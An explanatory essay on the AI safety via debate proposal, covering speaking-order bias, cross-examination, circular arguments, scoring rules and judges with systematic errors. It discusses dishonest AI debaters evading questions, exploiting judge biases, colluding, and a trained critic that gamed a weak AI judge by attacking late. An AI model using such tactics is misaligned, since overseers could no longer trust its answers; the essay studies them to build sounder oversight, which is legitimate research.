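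Suppose two debaters give different answers and both answers could be defended for N rounds. Christiano called what to infer from this "basically the open research question", and he hoped that the inferences would get stronger as N grew. He also didn't know how much a debater could justify in N rounds. Even after training, the judge would know only that neither debater expected to gain much from a challenge. But he doubted that more precise rules were what debate most needed at the time.

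### The advantage of answering first

The first AI in Demski's debate also relied on answering first. The AI that answers first can take the best answer, and its opponent has to find a different one. A judge who knows this has good reason to favour the first answer before hearing any arguments.

If the second debater agrees with the first, they have nothing to argue about and learn little from training. Developers could encourage disagreement by breaking ties in favour of the first debater. But then, once the first has given the best answer, the second's best strategy is to tell a plausible lie. As the first debater improves, the judge therefore has more reason to ignore the second.

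Vojta Kovarik, another alignment researcher, suggested letting both debaters answer at the same time, or letting the second repeat the first one's answer for a draw. Demski objected that both debaters are usually the same neural network, so they would often agree even before they were any good. Requiring them to give different answers would be worse, because both might have to move away from the best answer. Kosoy was less worried about draws, because a draw gives each debater a reward of 0 when it could have had up to 1, so a learning algorithm should keep searching for something better. She agreed, though, that debaters who give the same answer have no incentive to find flaws in it.

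Shah proposed sampling again whenever the two answers match. This could be slow, because if a model gives one answer 95% of the time, two samples will match about 90% of the time. Shah thought such frequent agreement probably meant training was finished, but Demski pointed out that a network can give the same bad answer twice. Shah then suggested deliberately picking different answers and correcting for how unlikely the model was to give them. Developers could also reward variety and phase out the reward over time. Demski accepted that some version of this would probably work.

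Another option is to let one debater answer first but hide the order from the judge, though the debaters might still reveal it. Alice could argue that Bob's answer looks like one chosen after seeing hers, or, if the debaters can inspect each other's internal workings, she could prove it. Kosoy proposed using four AIs to prevent this. Two give the answers and then leave, and the other two debate those answers without access to the first pair's internals. A coin toss that only the answering pair can see makes one of them the proponent. The proponent's reward is the probability that the judge gives its answer, and the other answering AI loses the same amount. The debaters don't know which answer came from the proponent, so they can't prove it to the judge.

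For yes-or-no questions, developers can assign the sides. Demski thought this basically solved the problem, but he passed on an objection from Misha Yagudin that such questions are rarely as simple as they look. Often the right answer is "it depends", and the debaters end up arguing about what the question means. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes open debate, in which one debater chooses its side and the other has to oppose it. If the judge knows which debater chose its side, the old bias can return.

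Demski reported a proposal by Scott Garrabrant to give the debaters different questions. Each of two unrelated assertions gets a defender and a critic. The defender of one and the critic of the other form a team, and the judge picks the better team. The answers no longer have to differ, so no debater has to settle for the second-best answer. To get a weather forecast from the trained model, a user would ask it to defend a claim such as "You will convince me that the best answer is the first one you mention in this defence." Demski believed that this removed the problem completely. Shah agreed that the safety argument doesn't need both debaters to answer the same question, but he thought a shared question made their answers easier to compare.

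None of this helps if judges favour a debater merely for speaking first or second. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), the experimenters balanced the speaking order so that it carried no information about who was right. Judges still picked the correct side 63% of the time when it spoke first and only 41% when it spoke second. In the 72 judgments where the experimenters hadn't tried to exploit a bias, the gap was wider, at 75% and 32%. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found a significant advantage for the second debater instead, so developers can't apply a standard correction. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), showing judges both orders made the bias less variable but didn't reduce it on average.

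### The doubts that remained

After reading OpenAI's rules, Demski said they were what he had needed to see, although they didn't resolve everything. He came to think the first-answer bias could be fixed, though the fix was a bit fiddly. He also thought all his concerns could be met if supporters of debate made a less ambitious claim and dropped the link to factored cognition, the idea that people can settle hard questions by breaking them into pieces small enough to check. Christiano replied that he mostly cared about the ambitious claim.

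Demski still doubted that a liar's argument has to end in something the judge can check. The liar might argue in a circle too long for the debate to expose, or make an argument so deep that the debate ends before reaching the flaw.

He also remained uneasy about a judge who accepts claims about enormous computations until somebody disproves them, which he called strange behaviour in a follow-up post, *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. He preferred a judge who assesses each claim on its merits and assumes nothing about whether the debaters could defend it. He accepted that this would limit debate to something like NP and give up the shortcut for long sums.

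Shah answered that under optimal play, a debater's failure to refute a claim is evidence that no refutation exists. He and Demski tested this on the question of what Plato ate for lunch two days before he met Socrates. Demski argued that if Plato ate fish but no evidence of it survives, "fish" is correct even though no argument supports it. Shah agreed that debate wouldn't produce that answer. An honest debater would say that nobody can tell from the available evidence, and if the opponent disagreed, could challenge it to give a better answer. When the opponent fails, the judge can conclude that the honest debater was right.

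Demski asked how the judge could know that the debaters were playing optimally, since working that out would be an enormous computation. He granted that a fully trained debate system's own play would in effect give the judge the answer. But the judge would still have to know that training had succeeded, and a transcript without refutations looks the same whether or not it did. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a protocol that lets developers check from the scores whether training succeeded. If the debaters can't support their answers with enough evidence that they actually understand, the first debater's expected payoff falls below a known threshold. The guarantee covers only claims that don't depend too heavily on a few pieces of evidence. This excludes a claim about the sum of a long list, where one wrong number changes the total.

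## Evasion, circular arguments and the end of the debate

The honest debater needs a fair chance to refute false claims, whatever rule the judge uses for unrefuted ones. It may know that a claim is false, and even why, but be unable to show this before the debate ends. Barnes and colleagues ran into this problem repeatedly in the second half of 2019, when they held debates at OpenAI with people in place of the AI systems.

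Debaters who understood the physics argued before judges who didn't. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that take careful thought but little mathematics. One puzzle is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. One debater honestly defended the right answer, while the other tried to win with a clearly worse one.

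Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. They had originally planned only to compare the accuracy of judges hired online with that of people who had read one explanation or none. The hired judges rushed. The team then switched to very smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters, but the debates still didn't work reliably, even when a judge spent about an hour on one. The team decided that honesty should have an advantage large enough to see without statistics, and that they should redesign the debate until it did.

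The team dropped questions that the debaters couldn't explain themselves. One was about the odd behaviour of slinkies. Videos show clearly what the spring does, but nobody on the team could find a convincing explanation of why.

### Getting a debater to answer

In the early debates, which had almost no rules, the honest debater often couldn't get the dishonest one to talk about the weak part of its argument. In one exchange, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly. The dishonest debater pretended not to know what this meant and asked a question to gain time. Other dishonest debaters ignored questions or repeated the most attractive part of their case in slightly different words. The judge soon lost track of which objections the debaters had answered.

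Barnes and colleagues therefore split the debate into rounds:

1. Both debaters present an argument at the same time, consisting of two to four claims in at most 250 characters.
2. Each debater objects to parts of the other's argument.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections to its own argument.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and the depth limit falls by one.
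5. When there are no challenged objections left, or the depth limit reaches zero, the judge decides the final round. Whoever wins it wins the debate.

Changing the subject no longer helps a debater much, because the judge decides only one narrow claim. To make the test harder, Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

A debater can also mislead the judge with only true claims by breaking up the problem in the wrong way. If the honest debater is allowed to attack only individual claims, it has nothing to attack. In their December 2020 follow-up, *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano added a question to every round: given the answers so far, which answer to the main question is better? The honest debater can make this the subject of the next round and argue that the claims don't support the conclusion.

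### Words that change their meaning

Narrow rounds made another trick easier. Suppose a dishonest debater argues for Y by claiming that X is true and that X implies Y. On one reading X is true but doesn't imply Y, and on another it implies Y but is false. The debater can choose the reading after seeing which claim the opponent attacks.

In one debate, a dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg floating in a tub, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but only by filling space below the waterline that the air used to fill, so the water doesn't rise. If "iceberg" means the ice and the air together, displacing more water would make the tub overflow, but the displacement hasn't changed. The debater could use the first meaning to defend the claim about displacement and the second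 to defend the claim about overflow.

The honest debater could try to explain the switch, but this didn't work reliably in 250 characters. The judge couldn't simply punish vague language either, since an honest debater with so little space will also say ambiguous things. Asking for a definition doesn't help if the dishonest debater already knows which claim is under attack.

### Questioning a saved copy

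Barnes and colleagues' remedy is cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The system saves a copy whenever a debater makes a statement. For a language model, this could be the same network with the transcript cut off at that point. After the debate moves on to one part of the argument, the opponent can clarify an earlier statement by asking the copy that had just made it a question of up to 200 characters. The copy has no record of which part came under attack. The opponent can show the judge this question and answer instead of making an argument, and the judge doesn't have to read the rest of the questioning.

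Their example with prime numbers shows why this helps. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, with three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". There are only four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. If the copy says that the second range excludes 5, the honest debater attacks the second count, because 7 is the only prime in that range. If the copy says that the range includes 5, the second count is right, but the dishonest debater has counted 5 twice, so the honest debater attacks the step that adds the two counts.

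If the copy's answers vary, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. The rules allow the opponent to question the copy about ten times and choose which answer to show. If the copy contradicts the debater's current position 30% of the time, ten attempts have about a 97% chance of producing a contradiction. But an honest debater who slips in 5% of its answers would also contradict itself at least once in about 40% of such tests. The judge would have to distinguish these slips from deliberate evasion.

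The copy can also refuse to commit to an answer, for instance by saying the question is badly framed. The debater then can't easily rely on the disputed claim later, because the opponent can show the refusal. Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several practical examples, but they thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat it.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the same idea in terms of erasing the opponent's memory of the current debate and then asking whether it thinks a statement is true. The debaters carry the answer back into the main debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) uses the name cross-examination for a different protocol, in which one debater states the probability of each next bit in a computation and the other either accepts the figure or stops the debate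 to dispute it.

Since nobody can copy a human debater, Barnes and colleagues devised two substitutes. In the first, a debater surprised by an answer can take the debate back to the relevant round. The opponent commits to an answer, and they replay the debate from there. This relies on some good faith, because a losing debater could keep going back.

The second substitute uses teams of two. When Alice suspects that Bob's answer depends on later parts of the debate, Bob's teammate answers the same question after seeing only the earlier part. Alice's teammate then tries to guess which answer came from Bob's teammate, and Alice's team wins the debate if the guess is correct. A reader of the report pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so any debater with less than an even chance of winning should demand this test. Barnes and colleagues hadn't tried the team version and expected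 it to have problems.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP is a much larger version of NP in which the proof of a correct "yes" may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. It contains all of PSPACE, and researchers believe it contains much more.

Ordinary debate can't go beyond PSPACE because the judge reads only a short transcript. Given enough time, a computer could work out who wins by trying every possible debate in turn, using little more memory than one transcript takes up.

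The same limit appears as ambiguity when two debaters disagree about a long computation whose state is too large to describe in full to the judge. Suppose the dishonest debater briefly describes the state at the start, middle and end of a stretch of the computation. If the descriptions were exact, at least one half would contain an error, and the honest debater could attack it. If they are vague, exponentially many middle states may fit the first half and exponentially many may fit the second, but none fit both. Whichever half the honest debater attacks, the dishonest one can choose a middle state that fits that half.

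In disputes between servers, a hash of the memory prevents this by committing each server to one exact state. Cross-examination can do the same without a hash. The honest debater can ask a copy of its opponent, saved at the start of the debate, for any bit of any state. If, for each bit, the copy gives one value more often than the other, its answers amount to a complete, unwritten record of the computation. The honest debater can search this record for an incorrect step, halving the range each time. That step involves only a few bits, so the judge can check it. If the dishonest debater changes one of those bits to avoid defeat, the honest debater asks a copy from the start for the same bit until it gives the original value, and shows the judge the contradiction.

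This works because the copy, like a suspect questioned in a separate room, can't coordinate its answers with the debater who is still arguing. Complexity theorists had already proved that a polynomial-time judge can settle every question in NEXP with two untrusted helpers who can't communicate with each other.

The argument also assumes that the honest debater can predict the copies' answers. Barnes and colleagues justified this by saying that the two debaters are copies of each other and so know the same things. One reader objected that copies given two different puzzles would each concentrate on their own. A possible fix is to have the debaters share their internal computations as well as their weights. The proof also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In Barnes and Christiano's follow-up work, debaters without it couldn't always find the error in a long argument.

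A dishonest debater also does best when it agrees with its own copies but is unpredictable to its opponent, which is a copy too. Barnes and colleagues compared this to two teams playing rock-paper-scissors, where all four players are copies of one another. Teammates lose if their moves differ, and they can't coordinate in secret. If they choose predictably, the other team beats them, but if they choose at random, they will often fail to match. The researchers thought cross-examination might therefore have no equilibrium, which would be a serious problem for a method that relies on training to reach one.

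UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, still lists as an open problem whether researchers could add counterarguments and cross-examination to the newer prover-estimator protocol without losing its advantages.

### Arguing in a circle

A debater can answer every question consistently and still never reach anything the judge can check. Shah gave an example while discussing market making. Suppose Alice claims that 8 − 5 = 2. When Bob asks why, she says that 2 + 5 = 8. When he asks why that is true, she says that 8 − 5 = 2. Both equations are false, but each follows from the other by adding or subtracting 5. (With numbers this small the judge would see the mistake, so Shah asked his readers to imagine equations so long that the judge could check only the algebra connecting them.)

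Alice's false claim has a false part, as the exposure argument requires, and Bob finds and attacks it. But the part is no simpler than the claim it supports, so he gets no closer to something the judge can check. In the debate about the list, each sum had to cover fewer numbers than the one before, but most arguments in words have no such measure of size.

A debate can expose a circular argument as short as Alice's because the judge sees the whole path from the first claim to the current one. After two moves, 8 − 5 = 2 appears for the second time, and Bob can point out that Alice is using the equation to support itself. Without that path, people can miss even a short circle. Shah imagined three people who each see only one question. The first needs to know 100 + 100 and asks the second for 2 × 100. The second asks the third for 100 + 100, and the third says 150. That answer is passed back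 to the first person, and nobody notices that the last question was the same as the first.

A debate can show the whole of a circle of k claims only if its depth limit is at least k, because going all the way round takes k moves. If Alice has a circle of 30 equations and the debate allows 20 moves, the judge sees 21 different equations, each of which follows from the next. An honest argument that needed 30 moves would look the same at that point. Alice could also reword a claim when she repeats it, and Bob would then have to show that the two versions mean the same thing.

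Demski was more worried about endless arguments, in which every claim rests on a new one. No debate is long enough to show that such an argument has no end.

Shah was inclined to think that debate could cope with long circular arguments, though he had barely thought about it. He hoped that the circular debater would get a stalemate instead of a win, and that most important questions could be settled in a fairly short debate. The honest debater could also say early that there wasn't enough time to decide the question. Demski didn't see why these points made Shah optimistic.

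### Paying for another round

Beth Barnes replied that debaters could lose points for going deeper. Under the rule she and Christiano describe, both debaters say at the end of each round whether they would give up a small part of their score for another round. If neither is willing, the debate ends. If only one is willing, it loses the points and chooses the next subclaim. If both are willing, one of them is picked at random. Without this penalty, a dishonest debater could return to the same question whenever it had control, and the debate might never reach anything the judge understood.

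Shah thought this would penalise the honest debater, who would have to follow the circular argument all the way round to expose it. Barnes answered that the honest debater wouldn't need to, because the judge trusts a claim only if both debaters agree on it. The honest debater can give a different answer without penalty and is penalised only for pursuing the disagreement.

In the earlier example of eight numbers, Alice says the total is 65 and Bob says 64. Suppose a win is worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1, with 0.05 deducted for another round. Bob supports his total with subtotals of 33 and 31. If Alice accepts both, the judge adds them up and Bob wins. If she disputes the 31, he gives up 0.05 points to debate it and supports it with subtotals of 17 and 14. If she then disputes the 14, he gives up another 0.05 points, and the judge adds 8 and 6. Bob then wins with a score of 0.90.

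Alice supports her 65 with the circular argument about reading the list backwards. If she doesn't pay, the judge has no reason to believe her. If she pays to go round the circle, each round costs her 0.05 and gets her no closer to a sum the judge can confirm. A circular argument therefore loses to an honest one that ends in something the judge can check.

If Bob has no such argument, the result is a draw. He can still say 64, but he has nothing to gain by paying for more rounds. The judge sees two unsupported answers and trusts neither. Barnes said that endless arguments would likewise lose to an answer with finite support and draw with an answer that had none. Demski thought her proposal might largely address his concerns. The proposal keeps the judge from accepting Alice's answer, but it doesn't reveal the right one.

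The size of the payment matters too. With 2²⁰ numbers, Bob may have to pay 0.05 in each of 19 rounds, a total of 0.95, which leaves him only slightly better off than a draw would. With 2²⁵ numbers, he might have to pay for 24 rounds, a total of 1.20, so he would do better not to prove his answer at all. A smaller payment would fix this, but Alice would then lose less by stalling. If she is about to lose and reaching the depth limit counts as a draw, she would rather pay 0.25 for five pointless rounds than lose a whole point. Barnes and colleagues listed forced draws among their concerns in 2019.

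### The last turn

Demski objected to telling the debaters how long the debate would be. In the final turn, a debater can make an indefensible claim because nobody has time to attack it. One turn earlier, it can make a claim that would take more than one turn to refute, and so on back to the beginning.

Alice can get away with simpler lies near the end of the debate, since the list she needs doubles in length with each move left. When no moves are left, she can safely lie about the sum of four numbers, because the judge can add only two. With one move left, Bob could expose that lie, but she can safely lie about the sum of eight. With two moves left, she needs a list of sixteen.

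Demski suggested ending the debate at random, with the same chance of stopping after every round. The debaters would then always expect the same number of further rounds, so no statement would be safer just because it came late. Suppose the debate has a 90% chance of continuing each time. A false sum of eight numbers takes two moves to expose, so Bob has an 81% chance of being able to finish. For 2²⁰ numbers he needs 19 moves, and his chance drops to about 14%, whereas a fixed limit of 19 moves would guarantee him time to expose a false total stated at the start.

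Christiano thought his advice about short debates already handled the problem of debaters knowing when the debate will end, because the judge gives little credit to claims the debaters have no time to defend. The advice also works against circular arguments, because the judge is very uncertain about the last claim in the transcript and therefore about every claim that depends on it. Alice therefore gains nothing by saving a lie for the end, but a true statement made then doesn't help Bob either unless the judge can see for himself that it is true.

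This is probably the better answer for the sum of a list, where the debaters can work out how many moves they need. But it requires a judge who isn't swayed by the last thing he hears. In a training experiment from 2026, an AI critic learned to call a solution correct before attacking it fiercely in its final turn, and the weak AI judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. With a random ending, the critic would have risked the debate ending before it attacked. If each turn had a 90% chance of being followed by another, a critic that held back its attack for five turns would have a 41% chance of never making it.

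*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a post responding to an early presentation of that work, recommends borrowing rules from American school debating. In policy debate, speakers may not introduce new arguments in their final speeches. The teams also reverse their speaking order for those speeches, so the side that has to prove its case speaks first and last in the debate.

Ethan Elasky, a former school debater who now studies AI debate, replied that school debaters must present their whole argument in their opening speeches. AI debate is meant to handle arguments far too large for that. He suggested recursion payments instead, so that a debater could buy another round to answer a false attack. Alternatively, the judge could ignore any attack that the debater could have made earlier. He also considered having both debaters speak at the same time, so that neither would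 see the other's final statement before making its own. But each could still save its best attack for its final statement, and the other would have no turn left to answer it.

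## Whether every false claim has a refutation the judge will accept

Even with fair rules and plenty of time, the honest debater needs an argument that will change the judge's mind. When the debate is about the sum of a list, one always exists. Alice's total of 65 leads to the claim that 8 and 6 make 15, and Bob only has to ask the judge to add them. But when the arguments are in words, a false claim might have no refutation that a person would find convincing, and a true claim might have a false refutation that is convincing.

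Demski considered both possibilities in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. He calls an explanation a "defeater" if it makes the judge reject the argument it answers. A defeater only has to persuade the judge, so it can be wrong.

### Defeaters for defeaters

Demski started from a hypothesis by Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher. Armstrong suggested that if an outcome violates a person's values, there is always some way to explain to that person what is wrong with it. If so, people could safely rely on their own judgment as long as someone trustworthy gave them these explanations.

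An AI trained only to argue against proposals wouldn't be trustworthy, because it could learn to talk people out of almost anything. Demski therefore also assumed that bad defeaters have defeaters themselves, at every level. It is hard to say what would make an argument bad if nobody could ever explain what was wrong with it.

A reader of the post objected that a describable flaw isn't enough, because the judge must also see that the description fits the argument. For example, a judge may know what double counting is and still be unable to tell whether a 300-page budget contains any.

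Demski had in mind a judge who can check an answer but doesn't always do so. He imagined someone who wants a short route through many cities and approves any route that the AI calls "democratic" or "peaceful", without checking the distances. The later turns of the debate correct mistakes like this one.

In the comments, Demski distinguished statements that nobody can refute in a single reply from statements that would survive a debate of many steps. He expected training to produce the first kind of honesty more easily. A judge who could rely only on that kind could not use the shortcut for long sums. To make the shortcut usable again, Demski suggested freezing the trained debaters and letting the judge consult them while the next ones train.

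### Scoring every turn

In Demski's version of debate, one of two AIs opens with a proposal, and they take turns until neither has more to say or the debate stops at random. After each turn, the judge decides whether the new statement seems to defeat the previous one, assuming that nothing later defeats the new one. If so, the speaker gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. A debater who concedes or says something unconvincing gets 0.

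In his example, someone finds a $100 bill and asks what to do with it. The first AI suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to a flat where pets aren't allowed, and recommends taking doughnuts to work instead. The judge agrees, so the scores are −2 and +1. The first AI replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many doughnuts. The judge agrees again, the second AI concedes, and both end with −1.

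Suppose the opponent has a probability r of successfully answering an attack. Ignoring later turns, the attack is worth

1 − 2r

points on average, so it pays only if r is below one half. If true objections are hard to answer and false ones are easy to answer, a debater gains by making true objections and keeping false ones to itself.

If the penalty were only 1 point, an attack would be worth 1 − r, which is never negative. Suppose a debater makes a false objection that its opponent will certainly expose unless the debate stops first, and there is a 10% chance that it does. The objection earns 0.1 points on average if the penalty is 1, but loses 0.8 if the penalty is 2.

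Demski chose the larger penalty because he wanted beaten debaters to concede. In a debate with a single verdict at the end, a losing debater has no reason to stop. If it can always find another convincing objection, whoever speaks last wins.

Concessions would also let the second AI avoid lying when the first has already given the best answer. Developers could then punish every lie if they had a tool for detecting deception inside a neural network. In a zero-sum debate, punishing every lie would prevent the second AI from playing. But two honest debaters would concede as soon as possible and get little practice at exposing lies.

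### The case for zero-sum payoffs

Vojtěch Kovařík, who had earlier made a similar argument about hidden flaws, concluded that the payoffs must be zero-sum. He imagined a debater who notices a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in the other's proposal. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but carry a 10% chance of confusing the judge.

Suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores −1, and the debaters start out even. Pointing out the flaw gives a debater a 55% chance of winning whenever the judge isn't confused. If a confused judge declares a draw, mentioning the flaw gains the debater 0.09 points on average. If a confused judge makes both debaters lose, mentioning it loses 0.01 points on average, so the debater does better to keep quiet. Kovařík worried more generally that debaters may leave each other's flaws alone when this raises their combined score.

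Demski thought this worry about collusion treated the training process too much like a person. If training rewards each statement only for the judge's reaction to it and to the reply, it should reinforce attacks that score points, even if both debaters would be better off without them. He granted that a debater might collude if it developed goals of its own.

But a lie can go unchallenged even if the debaters don't collude. Suppose the first AI lies and has a 60% chance of finding a convincing false answer to any true objection. Under Demski's rule, objecting has an expected score of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 points, so the second AI concedes and leaves the lie unchallenged. In a zero-sum debate, the second AI would object because it would lose by conceding anyway.

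### Whether the chain of defeaters ends

Shah argued that ordinary zero-sum scoring makes honesty the only equilibrium if honest arguments reach a point with no defeater before the debate ends. By assumption, every false argument has a true defeater, so the honest debater always has a reply. The liar may also have replies for a while, but eventually the honest debater makes an argument that the liar can't defeat, and wins by having the last word. The list meets this condition because a judge who can add will reject any objection to the claim that 8 and 6 make 14. If most chains of replies end in time but a few don't, honesty is usually the better strategy, though a debater can sometimes get the same score by lying.

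Demski replied that a liar might avoid the honest debater's argument. Suppose the honest debater says that 2 + 2 = 4 because 2 − 1 = 1, 2 + 1 = 3 and 1 + 3 = 4. The liar says that 2 + 2 = 5 because 2 + 3 = 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. When asked which of the honest debater's steps is wrong, the liar says it doesn't know, since the error may lie deep in a huge argument. It then asks which of its own steps is wrong. If the debate then follows the liar's argument, the liar can keep supporting each false sum with another. Shah preferred rules that require each side to answer the other's specific claims. If necessary, the judge could follow both arguments in parallel, though this would take twice as much work.

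Shah also argued that if every argument has a defeater, including every true one, no score based on the judge's reactions can make honesty the only equilibrium. The debaters learn what works only from what the judge accepts, so true statements could stand out only if some of them had no defeater. If all of them have one, then for any honest strategy there is another that lies at least some of the time and scores just as well. Shah suspected that either the second debater would concede whatever the first one said, or both would keep defeating each other's arguments until the debate stopped.

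Demski conceded that there was little reason to use the +1/−2 rule. It was meant for debates where a liar can always find another convincing objection, but no scoring rule can single out honesty in those debates. He wrote that his case for the rule needed assumptions "under which debate looks pretty doomed overall". Shah withdrew his claim that Demski's assumptions imply a form of factored cognition.

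Demski still suspected that a sufficiently intelligent opponent could find a convincing objection to anything. He hoped that training could still favor honesty, since convincing false objections might be harder to find than true ones, and a debater that had learned to be honest would have to learn all the skills of lying at once before lying helped it win. He thought it would be difficult to become confident of this, and he ended up trusting debate somewhat less.

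### Whether lying is harder than refuting a lie

Marius Hobbhahn, another AI safety researcher, had a similar exchange with Shah. Hobbhahn worried that a falsehood can be simple and intuitive when the truth is complicated. Anyone can say in one sentence that rent control will solve a housing crisis, but explaining why it might not takes some economics. Shah answered that the opponent can say "it's not that simple", give one reason, and continue from there, without having to teach the judge economics.

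Hobbhahn then imagined that accepted physics is fundamentally wrong and that both debaters know it. The liar can argue from the judge's existing beliefs, while the honest debater has to overturn them. But here too, the honest debater can start with inconsistencies in the accepted theory and introduce the replacement slowly. This persuaded Hobbhahn that refuting lies is often much easier than he had thought. He and Shah agreed that debate works only if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. He was still less sure than Shah that careful, well-meaning judges would always reach the most rational answer, and he had asked what happens if the judge stops listening too early.

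Shah's answer shows that attacking a case can take less work than building one. This helps liars too, because they can say "it's not that simple" about a true claim. The honest debater has an advantage only if the judge can tell a real flaw from an invented one.

Readers of Demski's post gave examples where this would be hard. One pointed to everyday arguments about whether the universe needs a creator, in which both sides have plenty of short, plausible replies but a proper answer needs a technical account of simplicity. The same reader imagined someone with a popular-science grasp of quantum mechanics who spends a week with two superintelligent tutors before taking a mathematical test. One tutor tries to raise the person's score and the other tries to lower it, and the person doesn't know which is which. The reader expected the person to do badly, since half of what they learned might be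 subtly wrong.

Another reader asked what would happen if each convincing rebuttal took twice as long as the one before. If the first speech lasts 10 minutes, ten speeches take about 170 hours in total. The chain of rebuttals might end, as Shah's argument requires, but the judge would have given up long before then.

### A model in which debaters reveal facts

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, worked out conditions for a simple case they call feature debate. The world consists of many separate facts, or features, and the answer to the question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on them. Both debaters know everything. They state their answers and then take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed N. Debaters gain nothing by lying about a feature, because the judge can check it.

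At the end, the judge calculates the expected answer from the revealed features, ignoring that the debaters chose which ones to reveal. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's estimate wins, and the payoff is the difference between the two answers' distances from it.

The truth wins if each debater has enough turns to reveal every feature the answer depends on, because neither then needs the other's help. Even one turn too few can make the debate fail. Suppose the question is whether the sum of eight numbers is odd, and the judge thinks each number is equally likely to be odd or even. An honest debater with eight turns can reveal the whole list. But if each debater has only seven, the opponent can talk about something else, leaving one number hidden and the judge still thinking that odd and even are equally likely. Both debaters then do best by answering "one half", which is always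 wrong because the sum is either odd or even.

Unlike Alice and Bob, the debaters in this model can't claim subtotals or attack them. Kovařík and Carey thought that letting debaters commit to high-level claims was probably critical to debate's success.

Some questions are unfair to one side. Suppose a machine is safe only if it passes eight tests, and it has passed them all. If the debaters have four turns each, the honest debater can reveal only four passes. The opponent only has to avoid mentioning the other four tests, because a judge who gives each of them an even chance of a pass will then put the probability that the machine is safe at 1/16.

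A dishonest debater can also use true facts to stall. It reveals an unlikely problem that would make the answer false, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal an equally unlikely fix. Kovařík and Carey show that a question can contain many such pairs, and that a single problem may take several turns to explain away.

Debate does better when each fact is independent evidence, like the pros and cons of buying a car. The judge can then add up the strength of the evidence as log-odds, and both debaters reveal their strongest evidence first:

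final log-odds = starting log-odds + N strongest items for − N strongest items against.

For example, suppose the judge starts at even odds and each unit of strength doubles the odds for the side it supports. The evidence for the truth has strengths 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1, and the only evidence against it has strength 3. After one turn each, the total is 2 − 3 = −1, and the judge favours the wrong side by two to one. After two turns each, the total is 4 − 3 = 1, and he favours the right side by two to one. With all the evidence, he would favour the right side by sixteen to one. The remaining error depends on how much more unused evidence one side has than the other.

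A short debate can also come close to the truth if most features hardly matter. In another version of the model, each turn reveals one binary digit of a feature. If each feature matters half as much as the one before, the error after N turns each is at most L/2^⌊√N⌋, where L measures how strongly the answer depends on the features overall. For L = 1 and 25 turns each, the error is at most 1/32.

Kovařík and Carey suggest a practical check: if the payoffs depend heavily on who speaks first, the debate probably isn't tracking the truth. Their conditions assume that the judge starts with accurate probabilities and updates them correctly. They warn that with a biased judge, the failures in their worst cases might become normal.

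### Judges who make the same mistake every time

One consistent mistake by the judge can break the proof for sums. Suppose the judge always thinks that 8 and 6 make 15. When Bob traces the error in Alice's total of 65 to that pair, the judge confirms her figure. If Bob defends the true total of 64, he eventually has to say that 8 and 6 make 14, which the judge rejects. This judge will therefore accept a defeater for Bob's true claim but none for Alice's false one.

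Asking the judge again would help if the mistake were random. A systematic mistake comes back every time, and debaters can learn where it is. Suppose a judge consistently gets one pair of numbers in a thousand wrong, and so would score 99.9% on a test of random pairs. A list of 2²⁰ numbers contains 524,288 neighbouring pairs, so the judge gets about 524 of them wrong, and Alice needs only one where the mistake helps her.

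*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes the same effect in AI systems that do safety research, where training for human approval concentrates errors where reviewers are least likely to catch them. Konstantinos Voudouris of UK AISI found that debate can backfire when debaters exploit systematic biases in the judge, according to *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026).

Voudouris and others have also suggested that diverse juries might reduce the problem. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested juries of AI models by giving some members a true general belief about the topic and others a false one. The judges read a debate and then discussed it. In juries of seven copies of the same model, outnumbered judges gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In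 juries of different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time.

Carro and colleagues say that the result for identical judges could challenge the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The result is weak evidence about debate itself, because the judges argued with one another and weren't trained to find errors. But it suggests that adding copies of a biased judge won't remove the bias.

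*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) looks for a protocol that could tolerate such mistakes. It assumes that people answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly, though nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob may choose any set of questions up to that fraction and change the judge's answers to them however he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives every such set of errors.

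This rule protects the judge from false claims, but some true claims will also fail. If Alice has only one way of splitting the list to defend her total of 64, Bob can win by changing the answer for 8 and 6. She would need extra support, such as several ways of grouping the numbers, so that a few wrong answers couldn't spoil all of them.

The guarantee also depends on which questions count towards ε. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally encounter, but trained debaters could steer nearly every debate to that 1%. Developers can see which questions the debaters ask, but they would still have to assume that people answer most of those correctly.

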